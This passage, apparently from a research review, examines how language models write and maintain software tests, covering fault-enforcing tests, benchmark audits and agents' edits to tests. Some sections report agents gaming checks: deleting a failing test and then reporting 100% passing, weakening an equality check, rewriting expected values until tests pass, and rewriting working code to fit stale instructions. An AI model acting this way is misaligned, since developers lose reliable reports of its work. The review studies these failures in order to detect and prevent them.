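For every test that revealed the fault, between 3.5 and 6.5 tests enforced it. The shares are uncertain because a few pull requests account for many of the cases. For SciPy, the 95% interval for the share of fault-enforcing tests is 8.4% to 26.2%. But fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones in all three projects, and 92 of the 145 pull requests had at least one fault-enforcing test.

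Many of these tests expect an error. In one SciPy case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so calling the function with its default options raised an error. Haiku 4.5 wrote a test that expects this error. A person would probably have wondered why a function should fail with its own defaults. Even without tests that expect an error, fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by 2.6 to 4.3 times.

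### Why keeping only the passing tests makes this worse

Most tools that generate regression tests keep a test only if it passes on the current code. If that code is faulty, this rule discards every test that reveals the fault and keeps every test that enforces it, which is the Regression Only Trap described earlier.

Revision can have the same effect. Suppose a model writes a test that correctly expects an order of 50 to ship free, but the code charges 5. The test fails with "5 != 0", and the tool returns the message and asks for a repair. Changing the 0 to a 5 makes the test pass. In the study, Haiku 4.5 had up to six attempts to get a test to pass. Charoosaei and colleagues also counted the tests that still failed at the end, which an ordinary tool would have discarded. Among the passing tests, which a project would keep, fault-enforcing tests made up 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29%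 in pandas.

All of these percentages apply to changes that contain a fault the existing suite missed. If one change in ten had such a fault, 100 of every 1,000 generated tests would be for faulty changes, and about 8 to 17 of the 1,000 would be fault-enforcing. Another two to five would reveal a fault, and the usual rule would discard them. On BOBA-Bench, agents got about one request in 20 wrong when they started from correct code. At that rate, these numbers would halve. So most generated tests do not protect faults, but the few that do are hard to tell apart from the rest because they pass.

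In the formula for the value of a test, a fault-enforcing test cannot catch the fault it enforces, and it adds a false alarm when somebody fixes that fault. That alarm might take up twenty minutes of an engineer's time. The larger risk is that the engineer, or an agent, trusts the test and undoes the fix.

### How long fault-enforcing tests last

Later work on the projects rarely exposed the fault-enforcing tests. The researchers carried 2,480 pairs of a fault and its test forward through up to 49 later pull requests. At the end, the test still accepted the fault in 85.5% of cases in SciPy, 82.8% in Qiskit and 90.9% in pandas. In nearly all the other cases, somebody had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Only seven tests, all in pandas, ever detected their fault, and they did so because later code crashed on it.

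It is not surprising that the tests lasted, since nothing in the simulation gave anyone a reason to change them. The developers' own new tests rarely contradicted them, which is more informative. By the end, a developer's test had failed on the fault for 36.3% of the pairs in SciPy, but for only 6.1% in Qiskit and 7.6% in pandas. The study could not simulate users reporting the bug, as they might in a real project.

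Charoosaei and colleagues then simulated 246 histories in which faults built up. They added a fault and its test at later pull requests wherever they could, or about one for every two pull requests. Some histories ended with more than 20 faults at once. Between 83% and 92% of the faults still had a working test that enforced them, and the projects' own tests clearly caught only 14% to 30%. The researchers call this a deliberately adverse stress test, so the results are evidence of what could happen if nobody checked anything, rather than a forecast.

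Other limits apply to the whole study. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one might notice more of the planted faults. The faults are artificial, and some are obvious mistakes that a developer would be unlikely to make. The model also did not see the text of the issue that the change was meant to resolve, which in a real project often explains what the code should do.

### Real bugs and larger models

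Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, avoided two of these limits by using real bugs and larger models. They tested 11 models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 318 Java methods, the same numbers of models and methods as in their study of coverage and mutation scores. Showing the models the faulty code instead of the fixed code raised the share of fault-enforcing tests from 0.5% to 3.8% and lowered the share of fault-revealing tests from 8.5% to 3.0%.

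The two classes are much closer in size here than in the study by Charoosaei and colleagues. One likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues did not make the models revise each test until it passed. Their larger models may also have been better at working out what the code was for.

But the models that wrote the most fault-revealing tests from fixed code also wrote the most fault-enforcing tests from faulty code, with a correlation of 0.90 across 13 model settings. This is partly because some models write more tests than others, but the correlation was still 0.72 for shares instead of counts, because a model that follows the code closely also follows its mistakes.

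Zhao and colleagues also measured how the code affects the model's choice of words. They took the tests that the models had written and had other developers' models score them. For a test T with n tokens and a piece of code C, the score is

```
S(T, C) = (1/n) × Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)
```

The score is the average log probability that a model assigns to each token of a test, given the code and the earlier tokens. A higher score means that the test is more likely under the model. With DeepSeek-V3 as the scorer, fault-enforcing tests averaged −1.21 after the faulty code and −1.31 after the fixed code, so each token was on average about 10% more likely after the faulty code. Fault-revealing tests showed the opposite pattern, averaging −1.30 after the faulty code and −1.23 after the fixed code. These differences are small for each token but add up over a whole test.

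Descriptive names, such as `test_order_of_exactly_50_ships_free`, can help a model work out what the programmer intended. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, asked older models whether a given assertion was right. GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of correct assertions when it saw the correct code with its documentation, but only 47% when the code had a planted fault. In a second experiment, accuracy fell by up to 15 points when the researchers replaced descriptive test and variable names with labels such as `test0` and `var0`.

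### Writing the tests from the description

Code may mislead the model that is writing tests for it, so Konstantinou and colleagues hid the code in the 2026 experiment on short programming tasks described earlier. The share of faults detected rose from 14% to 25%. The researchers also tried several ways of closing this gap without hiding the code.

Models that saw both the description and the code did only 1.9 points better than models that saw the code alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Models asked to summarise the code first, to reason step by step or to check their own tests still scored 13 to 16 points below models that saw only the description. Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it checked its own work and 4,374 from the description, but the smaller set detected more faults. Coverage was almost the same under nearly every method.

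On one of the three sets of tasks, the researchers made the descriptions vaguer or otherwise poorer, and tests written from them still beat tests written with the code by 11 to 14 points. A vague description can be enough for a simple task because a model can often guess what a function should do from a few words, but it could not guess a detail such as a shop's free-shipping limit.

Even the better method missed three-quarters of the faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) similarly concludes that, for model-written code, expected values taken from a written specification improve detection, but someone still has to check them. Tests written from a description can also reject correct code, as they often did in the BOBA experiments.

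### Replacing the code with a description of its purpose

Many functions have no written specification. Zhao and colleagues tried to recover one by asking the model to write a docstring describing what the method is meant to do, then giving the test writer the docstring instead of the code. In a more thorough version, the model first looked for logical mistakes and missing safeguards, then described how a corrected method would behave. The table gives the average number of tests per model in each class, with each class's share of the model's tests in brackets.

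| What the test writer saw | Fault-enforcing tests | Fault-revealing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 138 (3.8%) | 104 (3.0%) |
| Faulty code and description | 146 (3.8%) | 122 (3.2%) |
| Neither | 64 (1.6%) | 95 (2.5%) |
| Description only | 113 (2.7%) | 187 (4.5%) |
| Description after a search for mistakes | 87 (1.9%) | 230 (5.0%) |
| Fixed code, for comparison | 16 (0.5%) | 304 (8.5%) |

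Adding the description without removing the code had almost no effect. Removing the code without adding a description reduced the number of fault-enforcing tests, but the models then had to guess what the method did, and barely half of their tests passed on either version. Replacing the code with a description improved bug detection. With the more thorough description, the models detected bugs in an average of 87 of the 318 methods, compared with 45 when they worked from the faulty code.

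One bug was in a method that puts a tooltip into a web page without escaping special characters. The simple description left the escaping to the caller, and the model wrote three fault-enforcing tests and no useful ones. When given the more thorough description, which stated that the method should make the text safe, the model wrote five tests that revealed the bug.

The method requires one extra call to a model. On correct code, it produced about as many false alarms and as much coverage as the usual approach. On faulty code, the more thorough version of the method raised the share of tests that failed on both versions of the code from 16% to 18%, because the model sometimes invented a requirement.

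According to the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), the main weakness of these descriptions is that the model still derives them from the code. Zhao and colleagues read 318 of the descriptions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that 48 repeated the bug, while 198 described the correct behaviour. The model can work out what the code was meant to do when that follows from general knowledge, such as the need to make text safe for a web page. But nothing about `order_total > 50` suggests that the shop should ship an order of exactly 50 free, so a description of that code would probably repeat the mistake.

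### Checking a bug-fix test against the unfixed code

When someone fixes a known bug, the fail-to-pass comparison that benchmarks use is a simple way to check a new test. The test should fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, which only a test that reveals the bug will do. An agent that fixes the shop's limit can briefly restore the old `>`, run the new test and confirm that it fails.

An easy check to run on a test suite is whether it fails on the unfixed code and passes on the fixed code, but models from 2025 often couldn't write a suite that passed it. Sun and colleagues applied this check to suites written for 800 real issues. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed it for 10.2% of them, and its tests caught 36% of the mutants that the projects' own tests had missed. Newer models would probably do better, judging by the progress on *SWE Atlas*.

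Showing a model the bug report helps it write tests that catch the bug. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model that had read the report and the fix wrote tests that caught 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught five. Developers had written those tests without knowing about the bugs, so the comparison doesn't show that the model writes better tests than people do. It suggests that a good time to ask for a test is while fixing a bug, when the report, the old code and the new code are all available.

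A new feature usually has no old version to compare with. A test for the loyalty scheme fails on the earlier shipping function because that function doesn't handle members, so the failure doesn't show whether the expected value is right.

### Using the change's own description

A pull request usually comes with a sentence or two about its purpose, which, unlike a docstring derived from the code, is independent of the code. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Regression Test Generation*, tested how much this text helps a model write regression tests for 72 changes to eight programs that read structured input, such as a JavaScript interpreter and an XML parser. Their tool gave the model the developer's message and the changed code, ran the input the model wrote and reported the result back to it, for up to five rounds.

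The tool found as many bugs in under two minutes on average as a specialised random-testing program found in 24 hours. It still worked when the model saw only the message and no code. Some messages were useless, such as those that gave only an issue number. The tool found significantly more bugs when the researchers made ineffective messages more informative, adding 17 words on average.

These bugs were mostly crashes and memory errors, so the model had to find an input that triggered the bug but did not have to know the correct output. The study is therefore better evidence that a clear message helps a model find where to look than that it provides correct expected values. For the shop, a message such as "members ship free; the limit for everyone else stays at 50 or more" would do both.

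### Looking at the tests that fail

Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that tools should treat a failing test as a possible fault in the code and report it, as a developer would, instead of repairing or deleting the test. This would be hard, because in their own study only 11% to 14% of the tests that still failed on faulty code after six attempts revealed the fault, and the rest were invalid.

That is the precision when every change contains a fault. If only one change in ten did, and the model wrote invalid tests at the same rate for correct code, between 1% and 2% of the reported failures would be real. Harman and colleagues suggest a minimum precision of 80%. A project would need a good way to filter the failures before showing them to anyone, and Meta's engineers have been working on this problem.

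People can also check the passing tests. Charoosaei and colleagues recommend comparing each expected value with the specification or the pull request's description, not with the program's output. For the shop, a reviewer who knows the policy can see in a few seconds that "an order of 50 costs 5" is wrong. But agents' test changes are the ones that projects most often merge without review, so the people who could spot the error may never read the test.

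## Keeping tests matched to changing code

Even a correct test needs updating, because the program it checks keeps changing. The shop that deliberately moved its free-shipping limit to 60 dollars, for example, might have tests for orders of 49, 50 and 80 dollars.

- The test at 50 fails, and someone has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong. This is a breaking test.
- The test at 49 expects a charge of 5 dollars and still passes. But its author chose 49 because it was just below the limit, and it no longer is. This is a stale test.
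- Nobody has written a test for an order of 59 or 60. These are missing tests.

When the suite runs, only the test at 50 fails. The quickest repair is to make that test expect 5 dollars, but then the suite would pass even if the programmer had typed 55 instead of 60. In the formula for the value of a test, the failure at 50 counts as a false alarm, while the test at 49 takes as long to run as before but catches fewer errors.

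### How TEBench works

*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TEBench, a benchmark built from 314 commits in 10 open-source Java projects. In each commit, the developers had changed both the program and its tests. The researchers gave an agent the new program with the old tests. They told it that the program was up to date, that some tests might not be, and that it must not edit the program. The agent had to search the whole project for affected tests, whereas earlier benchmarks specified the test that needed attention.

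The researchers compared the agent's edits with the developers'. They counted a test as stale if it passed on the new program but the developers changed it. They found breaking tests in 172 commits, stale tests in 207 and missing tests in 199, and about 70% of commits had more than one kind.

The researchers tested seven configurations: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex, and the open-source agent OpenCode with Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

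### A 12-line change to jsoup

One of the commits comes from jsoup, a Java library for reading and writing web pages. When jsoup prints a page, it puts some elements on their own indented lines and leaves others, such as links, in the running text. The old code left a link in the running text if blank space came before it, even when the link was the first element in its block. The developer changed 12 lines so that jsoup ignores the blank space and gives the link its own line.

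Three tests broke because they expected the old layout. One was in the test file for the changed class, and the other two were in a different part of the project.

A commit changed the layout of the output, but a test called `unwrap()` kept passing because it strips out line breaks before comparing the output with the expected text. It therefore could not check the new layout. The developer rewrote it to compare the formatted text and added a test for an element that follows ordinary text, a line break or a space.

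Shang and colleagues looked closely at three of the agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode with Sonnet 4.6. All three repaired the breaking tests, and none changed `unwrap()`. Codex CLI added a test, but it covered only one of the developer's three cases.

Codex CLI began by running the tests for the changed class and fixed the one that failed. It found the other two broken tests only when it ran the whole suite. It stopped once every test passed and the tests covered the changed code.

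### How many affected tests the agents found

Precision is the share of the tests an agent changed that the developers also changed. Recall is the share of the developers' changed tests that the agent found. F1 combines them into one number that is high only when both are high:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Codex CLI did best, with a precision of 43.4%, a recall of 57.4% and so an F1 of 49.4%. The lowest F1 was 45.7%, so the choice of model or agent made little difference. The kind of test mattered much more:

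| Kind of test | Agents' average F1 | Agents' average recall | Recall of dependency tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking | 59.9% | 68.2% | 73.8% |
| Missing | 52.9% | 45.3% | 47.0% |
| Stale | 35.8% | 42.2% | 59.1% |
| All | 48.1% | 55.9% | 66.1% |

Precision was low partly because the agents changed too many tests. When the developers had changed one test, the agents changed about 3.6 on average. Some of the extra edits may have been harmless or even useful, since only the developers' choices count as correct in the benchmark. The models tested are also older than the best ones in BOBA-Bench, and newer ones may do better.

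### Why running the tests misses the stale ones

Running the suite and repairing whatever fails works for breaking tests but misses stale ones, which pass on both the old program and the new one. Healthy regression tests for behaviour that the change left alone also pass on both, so only someone who knows what a test was meant to check can tell whether it is stale.

Coverage doesn't help either, because a test like `unwrap()` can run the changed code without checking what changed. The agents' prompt had included a warning that passing tests were not enough and a suggestion to measure coverage.

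Dependency tracing uses the code instead of the test results to find affected tests. Shang and colleagues wrote a simple program that lists every test that directly uses a changed class or function. It found 66.1% of the affected tests, more than any agent. It missed tests that reach the changed code through other functions, as a checkout test reaches `shipping_cost`, or depend on it through shared data.

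The program also flagged more than 39,000 tests that the developers had not changed, over 120 per commit, so its precision was only 2%. Shang and colleagues suggest combining this kind of tracing with a model's judgement of what each test is for. That might find more stale tests, but a list based on direct use would still miss a third of the affected tests.

### Repairing a test that someone has already found

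*TestEvo-Bench* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) told agents which tests to update and which functions had changed. Across 509 Java tasks, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro each produced updated tests that passed on the new code about 75% of the time. Those tests killed about 45% of the mutants in the changed code, compared with 46% for the developers' versions.

Updating old tests cost more than writing new ones. Claude Code averaged $1.18 per update task and $0.88 per task that called for new tests, while Gemini CLI averaged $0.58 and $0.33. A limit of $1 per task would have cut Claude Code's successful updates by more than a third.

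Tests are harder to repair after large code changes. In *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 500 broken tests from 15 Java projects. GPT-5.4 repaired 345 of them when given the failure message, the changed files and related code. Of the 155 it failed to repair, the researchers gave the Codex agent the 27 whose commits had changed at least 100 files. Codex repaired 12 on its own and 20 when given the same three kinds of information. The size of this gain is uncertain because there were so few cases, with a 95% interval of 11 to 48 percentage points.

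In one of the failures, a commit to the database Apache IoTDB had changed how a test must create two of the objects it uses. Codex rewrote the test's assertions as if the program's behaviour had changed. With the extra information, it corrected the setup and left the assertions alone.

### Deciding whether the code or the test is wrong

In TEBench, TestEvo-Bench and the Codex experiment, the researchers had already decided that the new code was right, and the agent could edit only the tests. An agent could therefore get a perfect score without recognising a regression. If somebody had changed the shop's limit to 60 by accident, an agent with the same skill would write a test that enforced the mistake. To measure whether agents can decide if the code or the test is wrong, a benchmark would have to mix intended changes with planted faults, let the agent edit both the code and the tests, and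 not reveal which changes were faults.

*AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?* (Zilberfeld, 2026) describes a build in which an agent decided seven times that a test it had generated was wrong. Zilberfeld, who trains developers in testing, points out that a failing run proves that something is wrong, not that the agent's explanation is correct. Zilberfeld doesn't usually read the logs and had to ask Claude to search them for these decisions.

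*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that failed several times to repair a navigation test, then removed it and reported that 100% of the tests passed. The agent also altered a strict equality check in another group of tests, which then passed without checking the intended behaviour.

Models can also favour the old behaviour. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) found that when researchers changed what a program did, models often wrote tests that fitted the original version, probably because it resembled programs in their training data. Such tests can catch mistaken changes, but they also fail when the change is deliberate.

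### When one pull request changes both code and tests

If an agent edits both a program and its tests, a passing suite shows only that the new code is consistent with the new tests. To check whether the old behaviour survived, a project can run the tests from before the change on the new code. SWE-bench does something similar by resetting the test files before it grades an agent's work.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Codex CLI and Claude Code on projects whose instructions for agents no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the instructions, removing a median of 198 lines. When the researchers restored the original tests, those tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs, exposing the damage. Claude Code never rewrote existing code in this way, and neither did Codex CLI after the researchers added one sentence to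 its instructions.

Other evaluations of agents found no such problem. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, which was expected because the tasks called for new tests. No agent marked a test to be skipped, and no agent's version of the tests passed while the original tests failed.

Old tests also fail for harmless reasons, such as a renamed function, so someone has to sort through the failures. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* recommends that a person approve every changed assertion and every removed test. Changes to a test's setup need less attention, since the expected values stay the same.

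### How often agents edit, weaken or delete tests

In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) studied 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects, 18,375 of which showed signs of an agent's involvement. They compared these with pull requests of similar size by people in the same project. The agents' pull requests added tests more often but changed and deleted existing ones less often. In a typical project, 21.7% of the agents' pull requests modified a test of the code they were changing, compared with 26.4% of those by people. For deletions, the figures were 3.7% and 4.6%.

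Fewer edits could mean that agents leave more stale tests behind, or that people give them tasks that affect fewer existing tests. Deleting a test is not always bad. Milanese and colleagues cite a 2012 study of six Java programs, which found that developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the tested code no longer existed.

Weakening is harder to measure. The clearest sign is a modified test that no longer contains any check of its own. This happened to 0.79% of the tests modified in agents' pull requests and 0.49% of those modified in people's. A few projects accounted for most cases, and some of the tests may have moved their checks into shared functions. Milanese and colleagues conclude that their data cannot show whether agents weaken tests more often than people do. The study also covers only merged changes, not those that reviewers rejected.

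Pull requests from agents removed or rewrote at least one assertion in 14.0% of the tests they modified, compared with 13.9% for pull requests from people. Requiring a person to approve such edits would therefore mean reviewing about one modified test in seven, which seems manageable.

A more common problem is that agents don't change the tests. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, found that 50.4% of agents' pull requests that changed program code changed no tests. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in the Java projects but only 27.0% in the Python ones. When agents did change tests, coverage of their own changes rose in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. In the Java pull requests where coverage could have risen but didn't, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31, though there were fewer than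 41 such pull requests.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) found that 81.5% of 6,728 successful agent patches on SWE-bench Verified edited a test file. On a subset of the tasks, the tests that agents added caught 68.1% of planted faults, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. But the agents wrote most of their tests after the fix, and few of their runs show a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards.

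### What test upkeep costs

Few recent studies measure the time people spend maintaining tests. *An Exploration of Agentic Information Fusion for Test Maintenance Prediction* (2026) notes that this work can take a significant share of a project's testing effort, but that researchers have paid little attention to automating it. Chen and colleagues cite older studies in which outdated tests contributed to about a fifth of test failures.

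The best figures are for flaky tests, and they also predate widespread use of agents. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and Kapfhammer, 2025) cites an industrial case study in which developers spent 1.28% of their time repairing flaky tests, at a cost of $2,250 a month, which implies a team costing about $176,000 a month. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites a figure of at least 2.5% of developers' time spent on flaky tests overall, and describes the cost of rerunning tests as negligible by comparison. Both figures probably come from the same 2024 case study, so they don't confirm each other.

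Parry and colleagues also found that 75% of 810 flaky tests belonged to groups that tended to fail together, with an average of 13.5 tests per group. One repair may therefore fix many tests.

Repairing a test can be slow. *FlakyGuard* (2025), which presents a tool that fixes flaky tests automatically, includes a survey of 19 developers. Working from memory, eight estimated that the tool saved them at least a day per test, and the other 11 estimated less. Diagnosis also takes time. Engineers at the network equipment company Westermo still inspect nightly test failures by hand, according to *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026). The paper's trial of a model that assists with this covered only two failures, too few to show whether it saves time.

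The shop example used an assumed cost of $2 for an agent to handle a false alarm. Judging by TestEvo-Bench, that covers the agent's own charges but leaves almost no money to pay a person to check whether the test or the code was wrong. Tests that engineers run on a single change and then throw away don't need this upkeep.

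## Audits and public records of changes that passed their tests

A passing test suite shows that a program gave the expected results on the inputs its tests cover. How much more it shows depends on who wrote the tests and whether the author of the change could see them. Researchers can measure this by rechecking finished changes with other tests, human reviewers or the project's later history.

### Fitting a patch to the tests in view

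Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, reviewed 33 studies and audits of how well tests show whether repairs are correct. They call a patch plausible if it passes a given test suite and correct if it meets the requirement. They also distinguish tests that influenced a patch from tests first used after the patch was finished. Once an agent has revised its code in response to a test, that test can still catch later regressions, but it is no longer independent evidence that the code is correct.

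*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports how often generated tests accept bad patches. One tool wrote a patch for each of 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A second tool, running on the same model, wrote a test from the same issue description. The researchers then ran the developers' own tests, which neither tool had seen.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
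|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the developers' tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Patches that passed after revision | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed the developers' tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

The last two rows include a second stage. When a patch failed the generated test, the model was given the test and the error output and could change the code or the test, for up to 15 rounds. With Claude, 22 more patches passed their generated tests after this stage, but 14 of them failed the developers' tests. Of the other eight, one had already been correct, and the revisions broke two other correct patches, so the net gain was five solved tasks out of the 220 that entered this stage.

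One of the tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its admin pages showed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotation marks instead of double ones. The generated test checked one value, `{"foo": "bar"}`, and the first patch failed it. The revised patch passed by converting the value to JSON, but it showed the placeholder for an empty field if the conversion failed. The developers' test checked four values, including one that cannot be written as JSON and should be shown unchanged. The revised patch would have shown the placeholder instead.

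The loop stops at the first program that passes, even if it works only for the one input in the test. Models also sometimes pass a test without doing what it was meant to check.

When the researchers hid the test and told Claude only that its patch had failed, 14 patches went on to pass, but eight of those were still wrong. Better tests helped much more. When the researchers let the models work towards the developers' tests for the new behaviour, only 13 of Claude's 223 passing patches and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 were faulty. The faulty patches broke older tests, so even good tests for a new feature do not replace the existing suite.

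### Measurements on newer models

Both models are old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current ones. The closest newer results use different checks. *Done, But Still Working* covers 893 runs in which the small model Qwen3.6-27B ran its own check and it passed. In about half of them, the agent had run the file or module that the hidden tests belong to, and 28% of those patches still failed the hidden tests. When the agent had run other tests from the project, 40% of the patches failed the hidden tests.

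*SWE-Gate* (2026) adds a second test suite that checks whether patches meet constraints that a code reviewer might impose and that the agents knew in advance. Of the 644 patches from four models that passed the ordinary tests, 221 (34.3%) failed the second suite. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than average, with 67 failures among its 227.

On BOBA-Bench, where requests describe the behaviour that the hidden tests check, the failure rate after a passing run was only 8.3%. The chance that a passing patch is wrong therefore seems to depend heavily on how completely the requirement is stated.

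### Auditing a benchmark with stronger tests

SWE-bench normally runs only the tests that its makers selected for each task. Wu and colleagues describe an audit called PatchDiff, which ran all of the developers' tests on 877 patches that had passed and found 68 of them (7.8%) faulty. A project that runs its whole suite before merging can catch regressions that part of the suite would miss.

The same auditors then searched for inputs on which a patch and the developers' fix gave different results. They found such inputs for 260 patches, 215 of which had passed the full test suite. They examined 77 of these patches to see whether the difference was a fault, and judged 22 wrong and four right. They could not decide about the other 51, because it was hard to say what the program should do with those inputs.

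*SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests to the benchmark. Wu and colleagues report that these tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had previously passed, about one in five. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, they attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed an edge case. The shop's case of exactly 50 dollars is the same kind of edge case.

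The first version of the added tests was too strict for 53 of the 500 tasks, because it required some detail of the developers' own solution that a different correct solution would not share. The researchers had to revise or remove those tests.

### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

A project may not want a patch even if it is correct. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review agents' patches as they would ordinary pull requests. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests.

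The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. To measure how strict they were, METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and they accepted 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. On that scale, scores based on maintainers' decisions were on average 24 points below scores based on tests.

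Reviewers gave one of three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- It did not properly solve the problem.
- It broke other code.
- The code was verbose or did not follow the project's standards.

A unit test could in principle catch the first two, but not the third. METR charts the split for each model but doesn't give a total, so we can't work out how many faults better tests would have found. The mix also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more patches that failed to solve the problem than its predecessor did. Claude Opus 4 improved mainly because fewer patches failed the tests and more had poor code as their only fault, while Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the code quality. So for newer models, a growing part of the gap probably comes from faults that tests can't catch.

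Even when METR counted a patch as good enough if a maintainer thought it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores again fell to about half, so the rejections weren't only about finishing touches. But each agent had a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which a human contributor would normally have. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems and does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. The maintainers could not run the tests themselves. They were also told to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

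### Tests that reject correct work

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of faults in the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks, about 82 in all, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

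The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required one particular implementation. In a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

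METR's maintainers found far less of this. When they reviewed failing patches for 27 issues, the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one. The two results are compatible because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have flawed tests, and checked whether those tests could reject a correct solution. METR checked whether the tests had wrongly rejected the patches under review, and a flawed test can still correctly reject a bad patch.

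OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. That audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. This was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to human reviewers, and in 4.1% according to a review led by AI agents.

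OpenAI's explanation also applies outside benchmarks. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check their own change, not to define what every correct solution must do. A team that asks an agent to rewrite a feature and keeps the old tests can expect some to fail because names or structure changed, even though the behaviour is correct.

### Breaking changes by agents and by people

Public code hosting sites record what happened to real changes, including ones that no benchmark covers. Many of the studies use AIDev, a collection of GitHub pull requests. The ones by agents date mostly from the first half of 2025. Agents have improved since then, so the comparisons with people matter more than the absolute rates.

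*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that agents made breaking changes to Python projects less often than people did. A breaking change alters a program's interface in a way that can stop other code from working, such as renaming a function or removing one of its inputs. A tool compared the code before and after each change and looked for 17 such patterns. It flagged 3.45% of 23,333 patches by agents and 7.40% of 36,991 by people, where a patch is one commit's change to one file.

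| Kind of change | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Faster performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores, such as routine upkeep | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All five | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Agents did worse at refactoring and chores, which Ferdous and colleagues class as maintenance, and at performance work. Refactoring is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, so an existing test suite ought to help most there.

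These numbers are weak evidence about regressions, however. The tool reads the code without running it, so it would flag a renamed `shipping_cost` even if nothing else used the function. Changing `>=` to `>` leaves the function's interface the same, so the tool probably wouldn't flag it. Many of the flagged changes may be deliberate. The two groups were also doing different work, with human pull requests averaging about 36 patches each and the agents' about five.

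### Reverts and follow-up fixes

What happens to a change after it is merged bears more directly on what tests missed. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) looked for reverts, commits that undo an earlier change, in the 90 days after each merge. The rate was 6.1% for pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% for those by people and 14.5% for those by the agent Devin. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate. Kraishan searched for revert messages on the file that each pull request changed most, so some of those reverts probably undid a different change.

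Revert rates also differ by product. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of public repositories, found that projects reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits, and the agent OpenHands's commits 34% more often. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used bug fixes to trace faulty lines back to the commits that introduced them, and found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to contain such a commit.

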